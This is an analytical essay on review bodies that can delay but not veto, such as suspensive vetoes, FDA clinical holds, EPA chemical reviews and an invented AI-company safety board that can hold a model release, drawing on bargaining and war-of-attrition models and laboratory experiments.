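# Review bodies that can delay but not decide, and how they are outlasted

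## What a delay-only power is

A delay-only power is the authority to postpone an action but not to forbid it permanently. Some AI companies give a safety committee this kind of power over the release of new models. A regulator with a 30-day window to review an application may have it too, and so does the British House of Lords, which can delay most bills but cannot block them permanently. In each case someone else makes the final decision, so whether the delay changes anything depends heavily on the rules for how long it lasts, whether it can be repeated, and what happens if nobody decides.

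In an invented example, an AI company's safety board may hold the release of a new model for 30 days and may renew the hold once. The safety board is the reviewer, the body with the delay-only power, and the company's management, which wants to release the model, is the proposer. On 1 March the safety board gives notice of a hold, which is one use of the power. The notice starts the clock, which is the time limit together with the rules on what starts, stops and restarts it. On 31 March the board uses its one renewal, a further hold on the same proposal, which runs out on 30 April. If nobody has decided anything by then, the default at expiry applies, which in this case is that the model is released.

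The company's directors are the decider, because they can cancel the release or order it on 10 March against the safety board's wishes, which is an override. In some arrangements the decider and the proposer are the same people, and then the hold lasts only as long as they choose to tolerate it.

If the directors do cancel, management may come back in June with a lightly retrained version of the same model. The company needs a rule on whether such a resubmission counts as a new proposal. Counting a changed model as new does not always favour management. If management alters the model on day 40 of the hold, for example, counting it as new gives the safety board up to 60 more days instead of the remaining 20.

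### Vetoes, delays and advice

An absolute veto ends the matter, because no majority can overturn it. Such vetoes on policy grounds are rare in democratic constitutions, according to Bulmer (2017), in *Presidential Veto Powers*, a guide for people who draft constitutions. More often the president sends the bill back and the legislature can insist on it, sometimes only by a supermajority. Where insisting takes two-thirds of the votes, the veto mostly sticks. US presidents vetoed 173 bills between Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the end of Barack Obama's first term, and Congress overrode 16 of those vetoes. (If anything the count understates the power, since it leaves out bills that Congress never sent because it expected a veto.)

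The constitutional term for a delay-only power is "suspensive veto", but writers use it in two ways. Bulmer applies it to a veto that nobody can override until a fixed period has passed. His example is Ecuador, where the legislature must wait a year and then needs a two-thirds majority. *Suspensive Veto*, from the history site Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, uses the term for Louis XVI's power to refuse a decree until the next two legislatures had passed it. ConstitutionNet's *Suspensive Veto* instead calls a veto suspensive if the same majority that passed the bill can overrule it. ConstitutionNet's definition is better for working out who wins. Ecuador's president can do more than delay, since a bill with 55 percent support still fails after the year is up.

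A review body can't stop a project by advice alone, even if it has real powers. US drug trials are a good example, and they resemble the invented case quite closely. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, a sponsor (the company or researcher behind a trial) may begin the trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". The FDA may also write to the sponsor about deficiencies, but without a hold order those letters are "solely advisory", and the sponsor doesn't have to change the trial or reply.

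A power described as a delay can also be a veto in practice. The drug rules define a clinical hold as an order to delay or suspend a trial, yet the hold has no expiry date, and the trial may go ahead only once FDA has notified the sponsor that it can. A sponsor that answers every objection is entitled to a reply within 30 days, but if FDA misses that deadline, the sponsor still has to wait. The default is the opposite at the start, when the trial may begin if FDA does not respond within 30 days. After a year on hold, FDA may move the application to inactive status, and after five years of inactivity it may terminate the application.

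Some commenters wanted FDA to delay holds that were not based on patient safety until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. FDA replied, in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, that it had designed the procedure to fit a process that gives reviewers little time. That is a fair defence of acting quickly, but it does less to explain why the hold should have no end date. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also sets no time limit when it gives a committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed".

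The label can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the invented safety board had a permanent veto, but management could dismiss its members at any monthly meeting. The veto could then hold for at most a month. Bulmer describes both extremes in Cyprus, where the president has an absolute veto over foreign affairs, defence and security, and a veto over other bills that a simple majority can override.

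### What happens when the clock runs out

Constitutions differ widely on what happens to a bill if the president does not act on it. In Argentina a bill that the president has not returned within ten working days counts as approved. In the United States an unsigned bill normally becomes law after ten days, but it lapses if Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return (the "pocket veto"). In Benin inaction counts as a veto, which the legislature can override by an absolute majority. Where a constitution has neither a time limit nor an override, as Bulmer points out, a bill cannot become law without the president's approval. He finds such open-ended powers mostly where people expect the president to use them rarely and on legal grounds, as in Austria.

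American chemicals law shows how much a review body's power can depend on what happens when its time runs out. Under the old text, in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it made a new chemical. According to the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (2016), EPA typically dropped the case if it lacked the information to judge the chemical, and manufacture could start when the period ended. In June 2016 Congress kept the 90 days but required EPA to make an affirmative finding on each new chemical before it can reach the market. If the agency is late, it must refund the applicant's fees and still make a decision, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016).

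EPA has been late most of the time since then. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that EPA typically decided within the first 90 days in less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. A briefing from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), reports a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June 2026. GAO's figure covers only years under the new default, so it cannot show how much of the slowness the change caused.

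The old 90-day limit also probably constrained EPA less than it appeared to. On the day the new law took effect, EPA had 334 notices under review, and in 199 of them the applicants had already asked it to suspend the 90 days. Some wanted to negotiate an order on how they could use the chemical, or to run more tests; others had agreed to a longer evaluation. A one-day count over-represents slow cases, because quick ones leave the queue. Still, many companies suspended a deadline that favoured them, presumably because they expected a worse order if they let it run. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* gives the current legal maximum for these reviews as 180 days and reports that applicants still often let EPA take longer.

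A deadline does not by itself settle what happens when it passes. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that Congress can ask for action "within a reasonable time", set a nonbinding time frame or impose a hard deadline. Even a hard deadline may leave an agency's power intact after the date has passed. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) cites Dolan v. United States, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court held that some deadlines exist to hurry an official along and that missing them does not remove the official's power to act. Officials do miss deadlines. Wu cites a mean overrun of about 386 days from *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell 2008), which treats control over timing as a way of controlling agencies in its own right. That figure concerns deadlines for completing agency actions such as new regulations, so it should not be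 applied to 30-day review windows. The legal point does apply to them, so a late reviewer loses its power only if some rule takes it away.

Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that Congress should write more such rules, where a "hammer" is a default that takes effect if an agency does not act. Lipton is concerned about litigation that blocks regulations, and argues that inaction may look neutral but favours whoever prefers no regulation. Holds raise the same problem. If the invented company had left the default out of its charter, management would read day 61 as permission, while the safety board would read it as a continuing refusal.

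### How proposers outlast a hold

Outlasting a delay-only power means defeating it without answering the objection. The simplest method is to wait. In the invented case, management can ignore the safety board for 60 days and ship the model unchanged on 30 April. This works if the default is to proceed and if a 60-day delay hurts the company less than the repair would. It works better when the reviewer can renew the delay fewer times.

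Belgium strictly limits repeated delays, so a determined majority knows roughly how long it would have to wait. Under Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, three-quarters of the members of one language group in a house of parliament can suspend a bill that they think could gravely damage relations between the country's communities. The Council of Ministers has 30 days to give an opinion, and the house then votes on the opinion or on the bill. A language group may suspend a given bill only once. The King may adjourn parliament for up to a month, but not twice in a session unless both houses consent.

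With resubmission, the proposer instead brings the same thing back, perhaps slightly altered, until the reviewer tires or makes a mistake. If each attempt is independent, a reviewer that catches a bad proposal nine times in ten has a slightly better than even chance of missing it at least once in seven attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer can keep its notes from last time, but it also has other work to do. In Costa Rica, if the president vetoes a bill and the legislature fails to override the veto by a two-thirds vote, nobody may propose the bill again in the same session.

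A reviewer may also lose its power by using it. Each hold annoys someone, and enough holds may persuade others to abolish the reviewer or strip it of its authority. Louis XVI used his suspensive veto to protect émigrés and priests who rejected the revolutionary settlement of the church, and according to Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, this helped bring down the monarchy in August 1792. France was also at war and in revolution, so it is hard to tell how much the veto contributed. A reviewer still faces a dilemma, because it can keep its power safe by never using it, but the power is then worthless.

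### How reviewers prevail

A reviewer without a final say can still get a change out of the proposer. If sixty days of lost sales would cost more than fixing the model, management will fix it. The sponsor of a drug trial has an even stronger reason to give way, since correcting the deficiency is the usual way to end a clinical hold. Sometimes the threat is enough. Bulmer notes that a president who seems ready to veto a bill can moderate it before it passes, but that a majority may send the bill anyway to force the president into an unpopular veto.

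A delaying body can also bring in someone with the power to decide. The presidents of Ireland and Bulgaria can refer a bill to a court, whose ruling on its constitutionality is final. The invented safety board has no court, but it has up to 60 days to convince the directors, which could be enough if its evidence is good. The decider may even be the majority that wanted the measure. Bulmer argues that when a majority is divided, a forced second vote lets members change their minds without losing face, so even an easily overridden veto can stop a law. This seems to me the strongest case for a short delay, though it depends on there being doubters to win over.

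The proposer may also run out of time. A US bill that lapses after adjournment has to start again in the next session, when its supporters may have lost interest or lost their seats. A decree that Louis XVI refused needed two further legislatures to agree to it. Companies face softer deadlines, such as a launch date in a contract or the arrival of a rival's model, but a 60-day hold that runs past one of these can lead a company to abandon a release that the safety board had no authority to forbid.

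### Questions to ask of any reviewer

Six questions bring out most of what matters about a particular body, whatever its founding document calls its power.

| Question | In the invented case | A different rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock? | The safety board's notice of a hold | FDA's receipt of the application |
| What stops it? | Nothing short of a decision by the directors | The applicant's consent, in EPA's chemical reviews |
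| What is the default at expiry? | The release proceeds | The bill counts as vetoed, in Benin |
| How many renewals are there? | One | None, for a Belgian language group |
| Who can override? | The directors, at any time | Two-thirds of the legislature after a year, in Ecuador |
| Who bears the cost of waiting? | Mostly the company, in lost sales | The public, as Wu notes, when an agency leaves a known hazard in place |

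The available evidence answers these questions unevenly. AI companies and governments have begun to use holds of their own, which are the closest match to the invented case. These holds are few and recent, and much of the information about them comes from the parties involved. Safety pauses in other fields have a longer history, and accounts of them can show who objected and what happened next. But people tend to write up the dramatic cases, so these accounts are a poor guide to how often a pause works. Regulators' records can be used to count outcomes, but they omit proposals that companies dropped or softened before filing. Constitutional history covers enough time to include the abolition of a reviewer, though only in a few countries where much else was changing. Laboratory experiments can isolate how people respond to one rule, such as a deadline, but the stakes are far lower than those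 of a law or a product launch. Formal models show when a delay should change the result if the parties behave as assumed, but not how often real parties behave that way.

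## Formal models of delay, repetition and deadlines

In the simplest formal model of a veto, a delay-only power does not change which bill passes. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller 2017) places the possible versions of a bill on a line and assumes that every politician prefers versions closer to their own favourite. The legislature passes whatever its median member likes best. If overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes, the outcome depends on a more reluctant member, whose vote completes the two-thirds. If a simple majority is enough, the outcome depends on the median member again, who will vote for the same bill twice, so the veto only makes the majority hold one extra vote.

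Real delaying bodies do better than Miller's model predicts. The French Senate can hold up a bill until the government asks the National Assembly, the lower house, to decide alone. *Bicameral Negotiations* (1995), an article by the political scientists George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money, reports that the Senate still won many concessions on a 1974 reform of state broadcasting. Miller's model can't explain this because nothing in it takes time. A power to delay can be worth having if waiting costs money, if people learn something while they wait, or if the majority has other bills to get through. How much it is worth depends on which of these conditions applies, and the models don't all give the same answer.

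### Bargaining against a clock

Suppose a hold costs the invented AI company $10 million a day in lost sales, so that a 30-day hold costs $300 million. If the safety board offers on the first day to lift the hold in return for a repair, management should accept any repair that costs less than $300 million. In general, if a hold lasts T days and costs c a day, then after t days management should accept any concession that costs less than c × (T − t). After 20 days the board can get at most $100 million worth of repairs, and after 30 days it can get none.

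A board that wants a $150 million repair therefore has to strike its deal before day 15, but it may well need the first two weeks to find out what is wrong. The prospect of renewal helps the board a lot. If management thinks the board has an even chance of renewing for another 30 days, holding out on day 20 has an expected cost of $250 million instead of $100 million. An open-ended hold, like the FDA's clinical hold, has no expiry date, so its leverage does not shrink with the time remaining.

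These sums give the most the board could get, because in them the board makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Management can make offers too. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) worked out what happens when two players take turns proposing how to divide something and every refusal delays agreement by a round. Each player has a discount factor d, the value today of a dollar that arrives one round later. A patient player has a d close to 1.

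Player 1 keeps a share x when making the offer, and player 2 keeps a share y when making it. Player 1 should offer just enough that player 2 gains nothing by waiting for the next turn, so 1 − x = d₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d₁x. Together these give x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). If both players value next round's dollar at 90 cents (d₁ = d₂ = 0.9), the one who offers first gets about 53 percent. If player 1 values it at 95 cents and player 2 at only 80, player 1 gets 83 percent. Rubinstein also solved a version where each player pays a fixed cost per round. In that version, player 1 takes everything if its cost is lower than player 2's, and gets only an amount equal to player 2's cost if its cost is higher.

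*A model of intercameral bargaining*, a chapter of Tsebelis and Money's book *Bicameralism* (1997), applies this to parliaments. The two houses bargain over how to divide the distance between their preferred versions of a bill. In France the bill shuttles between the houses until they agree or someone applies a stopping rule. A house's power then depends on the rules of the shuttle and on how impatient it is for a deal. In *The process of intercameral bargaining* (1997), Tsebelis and Money trace this impatience to legislators' wish to look efficient, to fiscal or political crises, and to the fear that supporters will desert the bill.

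The Senate's share depends heavily on the stopping rule. Suppose the Senate values next round's dollar at 95 cents and the Assembly values it at 80. If the shuttle could go on forever, the Senate would get 83 percent of the distance between the two houses' versions whenever it made the first offer. If the Assembly can impose its own version in the next round, it will reject anything worth less than 80 percent to it, which leaves the Senate with 20 percent. If each house can make one more offer before the Assembly has the final word, the Senate's share rises to about 35 percent. The Senate's leverage therefore falls as the last reading approaches, as the safety board's does when its hold runs down.

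Tsebelis and Money also predict that the shuttle will last longer when one house is unsure how impatient the other is, and in *Bicameral Negotiations* they report that French data for 1959–86 support the model. But they ran no statistical tests for the years after 1980, when the left controlled the Assembly and the right controlled the Senate. The records also show only whether the houses agreed early, went to a joint committee or left the decision to the Assembly, not how many rounds there were. The most serious limitation for studying delay is that they had no comparable data on bills that never became law, so bills that the Senate killed by stalling are missing.

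Tsebelis and Money's case studies have a similar weakness. They cover six laws from 1971 to 1981, and according to Wikisum's *Tsebelis and Money*, an anonymous set of student notes on the book, the two accept that this is too few to establish cause. The broadcasting reform passed in as little as ten days, which fits the idea that a government in a hurry makes concessions to save time, while the Senate failed to get what it wanted on a 1973 bill about commerce and crafts.

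In Rubinstein's equilibrium the players settle on the first offer, so long delays need another explanation. Uncertainty about the other side is the obvious one, but not the only one. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on how they act towards each other, as when a union can strike or keep working. They found that fully rational players with perfect information may still delay agreement.

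The assumption that each day of delay has a steady and known cost is doubtful for real review bodies. Suppose the company loses almost nothing by waiting until a trade fair on day 25 but loses $200 million by missing it. The board's leverage then stays near $200 million for more than three weeks and disappears once the fair has passed. Management also has a strong incentive to understate its costs, and the reviewer can bluff about what it wants. *Bicameral Negotiations* gives the example of a Senate that would accept a small budget deficit but opens by demanding none.

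### Contests of endurance

Sometimes no compromise is possible, because the company either ships the model unchanged or repairs it. The standard formal model for this is the war of attrition, in which both sides lose more the longer they hold out, and the first to quit loses the prize to the other. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, later worked out every equilibrium outcome for two sides that know each other's payoffs.

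Suppose the safety board can renew its hold without limit. Each day of delay costs management $10 million, and shipping unchanged is worth $200 million more to management than shipping with the repair. The board's stakes are harder to put in dollars, but suppose each day costs it $2 million in staff time and goodwill, and it values the repair at $100 million.

If management knew the day on which the board would give in, it would either wait for that day or quit at once. In the equilibrium that most interests theorists, both sides therefore quit at unpredictable times. Management keeps going only if one more day is worth at least what it costs. The day costs $10 million, and it brings the $200 million prize if the board happens to quit. For management to be exactly indifferent, the board must quit at a rate of 10/200, or 5 percent a day. The board is indifferent if management quits at 2/100,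 or 2 percent a day. Writing c for a side's daily cost, v for its prize and h for its quitting rate:

- h(board) = c(management) / v(management)
- h(management) = c(board) / v(board)

Oddly, this means that when the sides are unequal, the stronger one is more likely to give in first. The board is stronger here, since its prize is worth 50 days of waiting and management's is worth only 20, yet it quits faster and gives in first about 71 percent of the time. If management's daily cost doubled, the board would quit at 10 percent a day and management still at 2 percent, so the board would lose 83 percent of the time. The bargaining model leads to the opposite advice, that a board should raise management's cost of waiting as much as it can. In this model, a side's own costs don't affect its quitting rate, because that rate has to keep its opponent indifferent between quitting and waiting. On average,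 neither side gains from fighting, since both would do just as well by quitting at the start.

That result is a poor basis for advice. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls it "quirky" and cites earlier theorists who thought the weaker side should concede immediately. The game also has equilibria in which that happens. With no end date, either side may quit at once if it is convinced that the other never will, so expectations can decide the contest before it starts. According to Hendricks and colleagues, the equilibria with random quitting are most likely to exist when the game has no end date or the sides are alike. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that these equilibria disappear if the running payoffs fluctuate at random, even slightly, and the two sides would get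 different amounts from quitting.

#### What a deadline changes

In theory, a fixed expiry date settles the contest in management's favor. Suppose the hold ends on day 30 and the company may then ship. With fewer than 20 days left, management won't quit, because the remaining wait costs less than the $200 million prize. The board can work this out, so it should quit by day 10 rather than keep paying $2 million a day for nothing. But if management expects the board to quit on day 10, it has no reason to give in on day 9, so the board should quit on day 9 instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the board should quit on day 1.

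A longer hold doesn't help the board. With a 300-day hold, the argument starts from day 280 and the board still gives up immediately. If the default is reversed, so that the model stays blocked when the hold expires, management gives up on day 1. These results follow from the conditions that Hendricks and colleagues set out for equilibria without empty threats. In this formal model, the outcome therefore depends on the default at expiry, not on the length of the hold.

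This doesn't quite describe review bodies, probably because it assumes that each day of delay costs the board $2 million. Members who draw the same salary whether or not a hold is in force may lose nothing by waiting. They can hold out for all 30 days, and since management knows this, the board again has $300 million of leverage on day 1. But members who expect management to dismiss them for holding a release may lose far more than $2 million a day. A reviewer with an expiring hold therefore needs protection from being penalized for using it, and secure tenure and a separate budget may help more than extending the hold by a month.

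An approaching election doesn't always bring a deal. Ortner (2013), in *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power*, modeled two parties that negotiate before an election, where the policy they adopt affects how much power each will have later. In the model, long gridlock can arise when the election is near and the parties are about equally strong.

#### What private information changes

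Usually each side knows its own stakes but can only guess at the other's. Myatt analysed this case after adding a small disturbance to the game, such as a slight chance that a player is unable to quit, or a very distant time limit after which the prize is awarded at random. The game then has only one equilibrium, in which the side that looks weaker beforehand almost always quits at the start, even if it actually values the prize more.

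The weaker-looking side leaves instantly only if the disturbance is tiny. With a larger one it leaves quickly, and sides that look about equal still fight. But if Myatt is even roughly right, a reviewer's reputation matters more than the strength of its case in a particular dispute. A new safety board that has never held a release would start at a disadvantage, however good its evidence, and might reasonably fight hard over its first hold to look strong in later ones. Laboratory contests can test some of this, because the experimenter sets the costs and prizes.

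### Resubmission as repeated sampling

A proposer can often try again after a refusal, as patent applicants do when they refile. Suppose a reviewer stops a bad proposal 80 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of stopping it five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the proposal has about a 67 percent chance of getting through within five tries. Even if the reviewer stops it 95 percent of the time, that chance is about 23 percent. To keep it below 10 percent, the reviewer would have to stop nearly 98 percent of bad proposals on each attempt.

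The proposer's incentives make this worse. If success is worth $200 million and each attempt has a 20 percent chance, an attempt is worth $40 million on average. A proposer who pays less than that to resubmit should keep going until it succeeds, because if attempts are independent, a refusal doesn't change the next one's chance of success. A filing fee of a few thousand dollars won't deter anyone with stakes this large.

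Banning resubmission would also block some good proposals, since reviewers sometimes reject them by mistake. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad, and the reviewer passes good ones 80 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent of the time. With a single try each, a fifth of the good proposals fail, and about 3 percent of approvals are bad. With up to five tries, almost every good proposal passes, but the bad share of approvals rises to about 7 percent. That trade may be acceptable when a bad approval does little harm, as with a minor licence.

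All these figures assume that repeated reviews are independent, which is very unlikely to hold exactly. One reason is that a reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of flaws each time. Suppose its tests always detect four-fifths of possible flaws and never detect the rest. A flawed proposal resubmitted unchanged then gets the same answer every time, so its chance of ever being approved is 20 percent whether it is submitted once or fifty times.

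Memory of past refusals has a similar effect. A reviewer that keeps its file might look harder each time, halving its chance of missing the flaw with every attempt, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on. The proposal would then have a 34 percent chance of getting through within five tries, about half the original figure, and only about a 35 percent chance with unlimited tries. Requiring the proposer to disclose earlier refusals could therefore do more good than modestly improving the tests.

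But the proposer also learns from each refusal what the reviewer looks for, and it can alter the proposal to pass the test without removing the flaw. If the reviewer's chance of stopping the proposal falls by ten points per attempt, from 80 percent on the first to 40 percent on the fifth, the proposal gets through within five tries 93 percent of the time. The chance of success within five attempts can therefore range from 20 to 93 percent, depending on who learns more from a refusal. A reviewer with high staff turnover and poor records is at a disadvantage, particularly if it has to give detailed reasons for each refusal.

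### The value of time to learn

Besides putting pressure on the proposer, a hold can be useful because it gives people time to learn more. This idea goes back to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued in the 1970s that it is worth keeping an irreversible choice open if better information may arrive.

A delay is worth its cost if

p × r × s × H > cost of delay

where p is the chance that the proposal would cause harm H, r is the chance that testing during the hold finds the problem if there is one, and s is the chance that the decider acts on the finding. Suppose the new model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, a month of testing would find the problem half the time, and the directors would act on half of such findings. The hold then prevents an expected $500 million of harm, and it costs $300 million in lost sales. If the directors would act on only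 one finding in five, the hold prevents $200 million of harm and isn't worth having. The break-even point is s = 0.3.

A reviewer with a veto could act on its own findings, so s would be 1 and the same month of testing would be worth $1 billion instead of $500 million. The difference is the value lost because the reviewer can only delay. It can recover some of that value by reporting early and clearly. A finding that reaches the directors on day 28 leaves them two days to understand it before the default applies.

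Renewals are harder to justify than first holds. If a month of testing finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 2 percent to about 1 percent. A second month of equally good testing, with s still at 0.5, is worth about $250 million but costs another $300 million. The calculation changes if the first month turned up something suspicious, which is a reason to make renewal depend on new evidence rather than automatic.

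The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of safe models fail the test, the directors act on half of those failures, and each needless cancellation costs $2 billion. False alarms then reduce the value of the hold by about $49 million. That isn't enough to change the answer here, but false alarms could change it if the test were cruder or the product less dangerous.

Who bears the harm also matters. The company pays the full $300 million for the delay but might bear only a tenth of the $100 billion harm. The hold is then worth $50 million to management, less than it costs, so management would rather ship. This is the main argument for giving the power to someone other than the proposer. It also suggests that s will be low wherever the proposer and the decider are the same people.

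Nobody knows p or H for a new technology with much confidence, so the formula is more useful for working out what one would have to believe to justify a hold. With r and s at one half, a $300 million hold pays if the chance of a $100 billion harm is above 1.2 percent. A reader who thinks the chance is one in a thousand should oppose the hold.

People are probably most likely to misjudge r, which should include only what the reviewer finds because of the hold. If the company would have run the same tests anyway, or if the board spends its month arguing about access to the model, r is close to zero. If the company can withdraw the model after release, H should include only the harm done before the withdrawal, and releasing the model to a few customers and watching what happens may be better than a hold.

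### Obstruction as a signal

These explanations don't account for why legislators regularly obstruct bills they know will pass, without getting a concession or learning anything. *Signaling through Obstruction* (Patty 2016) models a legislator who wants to be re-elected. Obstruction can show voters the legislator's commitment precisely because it is wasteful. Several nights on the Senate floor in a lost cause are better evidence of commitment than a speech against the bill, which anyone can make with little effort.

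Suppose a reputation for taking safety seriously is worth 10 points to a member of the safety board. Each day of a hold, a sincere member loses 1 point, while a member who only wants to look careful loses 3 because they care more about management's favour. A four-day hold is credible because the pretender would lose 12 points to gain 10. A two-day hold isn't, because the pretender would lose only 6. In Gibbs (2024), *Senators use obstructions like the filibuster to signal policy priorities*, which models a US Senate where parties care about both policy and reputation, the signal likewise depends mainly on what the sender gives up.

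Because some holds may be for show, the number of holds is a bad measure of a reviewer's influence. A hold that burdens the board can still affect the decision if the directors are part of the audience. If they know that every hold is a heavy burden on the board, they have a reason to take the board's evidence seriously, and s goes up.

Delaying a bill fails as a signal to voters if it takes little effort or if they can't see who made the effort. Senators can also place a "hold" by privately warning their party leader that they will object to a bill. This takes little effort and may go unnoticed, so a hold can block a bill while voters learn little about the senator.

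### Limited obstruction and the agenda

Fong and Krehbiel (2018), in *Limited Obstruction*, agree that legislators obstruct to send signals, but point out that signalling doesn't explain which bills get obstructed. In 2009 and 2010, the Republican minority in the US Senate slowed several bills that later passed unanimously or nearly so. It then let the Democrats ratify New START, an arms treaty that most Republicans opposed, with little resistance. Fong and Krehbiel's explanation is that the minority used delay to influence how the majority spent its limited time.

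Their basic model has two players, an agenda setter and an obstructer, and a session of two periods. The setter can pass any bill it likes, and the obstructer can't stop it. The obstructer first announces, for each bill, whether passing it will take one period or two. The setter then chooses what to pass in the time available. If the obstructer delays everything, the setter spends the whole session on its favourite bill. If both players prefer some pair of bills to that outcome, the obstructer can do better by letting the pair through quickly and threatening to delay everything else.

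Fong and Krehbiel illustrate this with the last weeks of the 2009–10 Congress, using values they chose themselves to show the logic. The Democrats most wanted the DISCLOSE Act on campaign finance (worth 6 to them and −5 to the Republicans), followed by the repeal of the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" policy on gay people in the military (5 and −3) and New START (3 and −1).

| What passes | Value to the Democrats | Value to the Republicans |
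|---|---|---|
| DISCLOSE Act alone | 6 | −5 |
| DISCLOSE Act and repeal | 11 | −8 |
| DISCLOSE Act and New START | 9 | −6 |
| Repeal and New START | 8 | −4 |

Without obstruction, the Democrats would pass the DISCLOSE Act and the repeal. If the Republicans delayed everything, the DISCLOSE Act would pass alone. The Republicans do best by delaying only the DISCLOSE Act, because the Democrats then prefer the repeal and the treaty together (8) to the DISCLOSE Act alone (6). The repeal and the treaty did pass, and the DISCLOSE Act did not. That isn't strong evidence for the model, since a motion to end debate on the DISCLOSE Act had already failed by one vote. Fong and Krehbiel also say that the example is not a test. A proper test is close to impossible, because nobody can list all the bills that a majority could have passed with more time.

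The example still shows why delaying everything is usually a mistake. It is the best strategy only if the two sides disagree so completely that no acceptable pair exists, for instance if every bill hurts one side exactly as much as it helps the other. Several obstructers also make a deal harder, because each of them must find the pair acceptable. In longer sessions, the obstructer's power is weaker than the example suggests. The setter's top priority typically passes anyway, and the obstructer changes the second-tier items instead. A safety board that cleared minor releases quickly and delayed others might well reshape a company's release schedule, but by this logic it probably couldn't displace the flagship model.

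The board can use the strategy only against a company that is short of time. A company with only one model in the queue, or with enough staff to take several through review at once, loses nothing by waiting for the board. The obstructer also has to be believed when it promises to delay some bills and spare others. Fong and Krehbiel assume this in their basic model, but their appendix describes ways to make such threats credible.

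Their paper also explains why the majority doesn't simply abolish the delay, a question the other models leave out. They add a moderate member whose vote the setter needs both to pass bills and, unless the obstructer agrees, to change the rules. In their example, obstruction replaces a bill that the moderate barely likes with one that the moderate likes more. The moderate gets a payoff of 8 with obstruction and 6 without it, so votes to keep it. The power to delay survives if the moderate and the obstructer both prefer the bills that pass under it to those that the setter would choose alone.

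A reviewer therefore needs an ally whose vote the proposer also needs. If the directors all want what management wants, the safety board has no such ally, and the directors can abolish its power as soon as it gets in their way. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found something similar among institutions with stronger powers, such as upper houses with an absolute veto. Restrictive institutions were more likely to be weakened or abolished unless their political make-up consistently matched that of the body they could block.

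## Laboratory experiments on waiting contests and deadlines

When both sides know each other's payoffs, the war of attrition has an equilibrium in which the stronger side usually gives in first. Experimenters have mostly studied a version where players know only their own costs. In that version, the weaker side usually gives in first.

### Who quits first

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, had 282 people at the University of Mannheim compete in pairs for a prize of 100 points, worth 50 euro cents. In the version they used most, the computer gave each player a waiting cost between 2.2 and 4.4 points per second. Players knew the range and their own cost, but not their opponent's. A clock ran until one of them pressed a button to stop. The other won the prize, and both paid for the time that had passed. Most people played 24 rounds and changed partners every six.

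If the lowest possible cost is a and the highest is b, a player with cost c should in equilibrium hold out for

(100/a) × ln[(b − a)c / ((c − a)b)] seconds.

A player who loses 4 points a second should therefore quit after about 5 seconds, and one who loses 3.3 after about 18. A player who loses 2.75 should hold out for 42 seconds, losing about 115 points for a prize worth 100. The model allows this because points already lost can't be recovered, so the player only has to consider whether waiting another second is worth the points it will use up.

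Players with higher costs did quit sooner, but on average people held out for about 18 percent less time than the equilibrium predicts. This surprised Hörisch and Kirchkamp, because people usually overspend in laboratory contests, as they did in four of five earlier studies of auctions in which every bidder pays their own bid and only the highest bidder wins. The results were much the same whether partners changed every round or stayed together for six, so players probably weren't quitting early because they had learned to go easy on each other. Players also didn't get closer to the prediction with practice. Risk aversion might explain the early quitting, since cautious players should quit earlier in this game, but players also had little reason to calculate carefully with 50 cents at stake.

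In another version, which in theory is the same game, 50 of the players typed in beforehand how long they would hold out, and the computer settled the contest at once. The shortfall was about 8 percent, which Hörisch and Kirchkamp could not distinguish from zero. They concluded that people behave differently when they watch the cost rise. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between 18 and 8 percent is only slightly larger than its standard error. If they are right, a review board could protect itself by fixing the length of a hold in advance.

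Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, got results much closer to the theory. Their 190 subjects, at two American universities, played firms in a market with room for only one. Each firm earned 100 points a second while both stayed and 400 once it was alone, and each had a private cost per second of staying. Every second there was a 1 percent chance that the round would end, so nobody faced a fixed deadline. Subjects played 20 rounds with changing partners and received $1 per 3,000 points for one round chosen at random, which came to about $15 each with the fee for showing up. (The paper speaks of 3,800 contests, but 190 people playing 20 rounds in pairs makes 1,900, so it probably counts each contest once per player.)

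In the second half of each session, the player with the higher cost left first in 76 percent of the pairs whose rounds lasted long enough to test the prediction. The player with the lower cost left first in 18 percent, and in the other 6 percent the round ended before anyone left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost player left first almost every time. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero. It isn't clear why these players fought for as long as the theory predicts and the Mannheim players didn't. Oprea and colleagues looked only at experienced players, but that probably isn't the reason, because practice made no difference in Mannheim.

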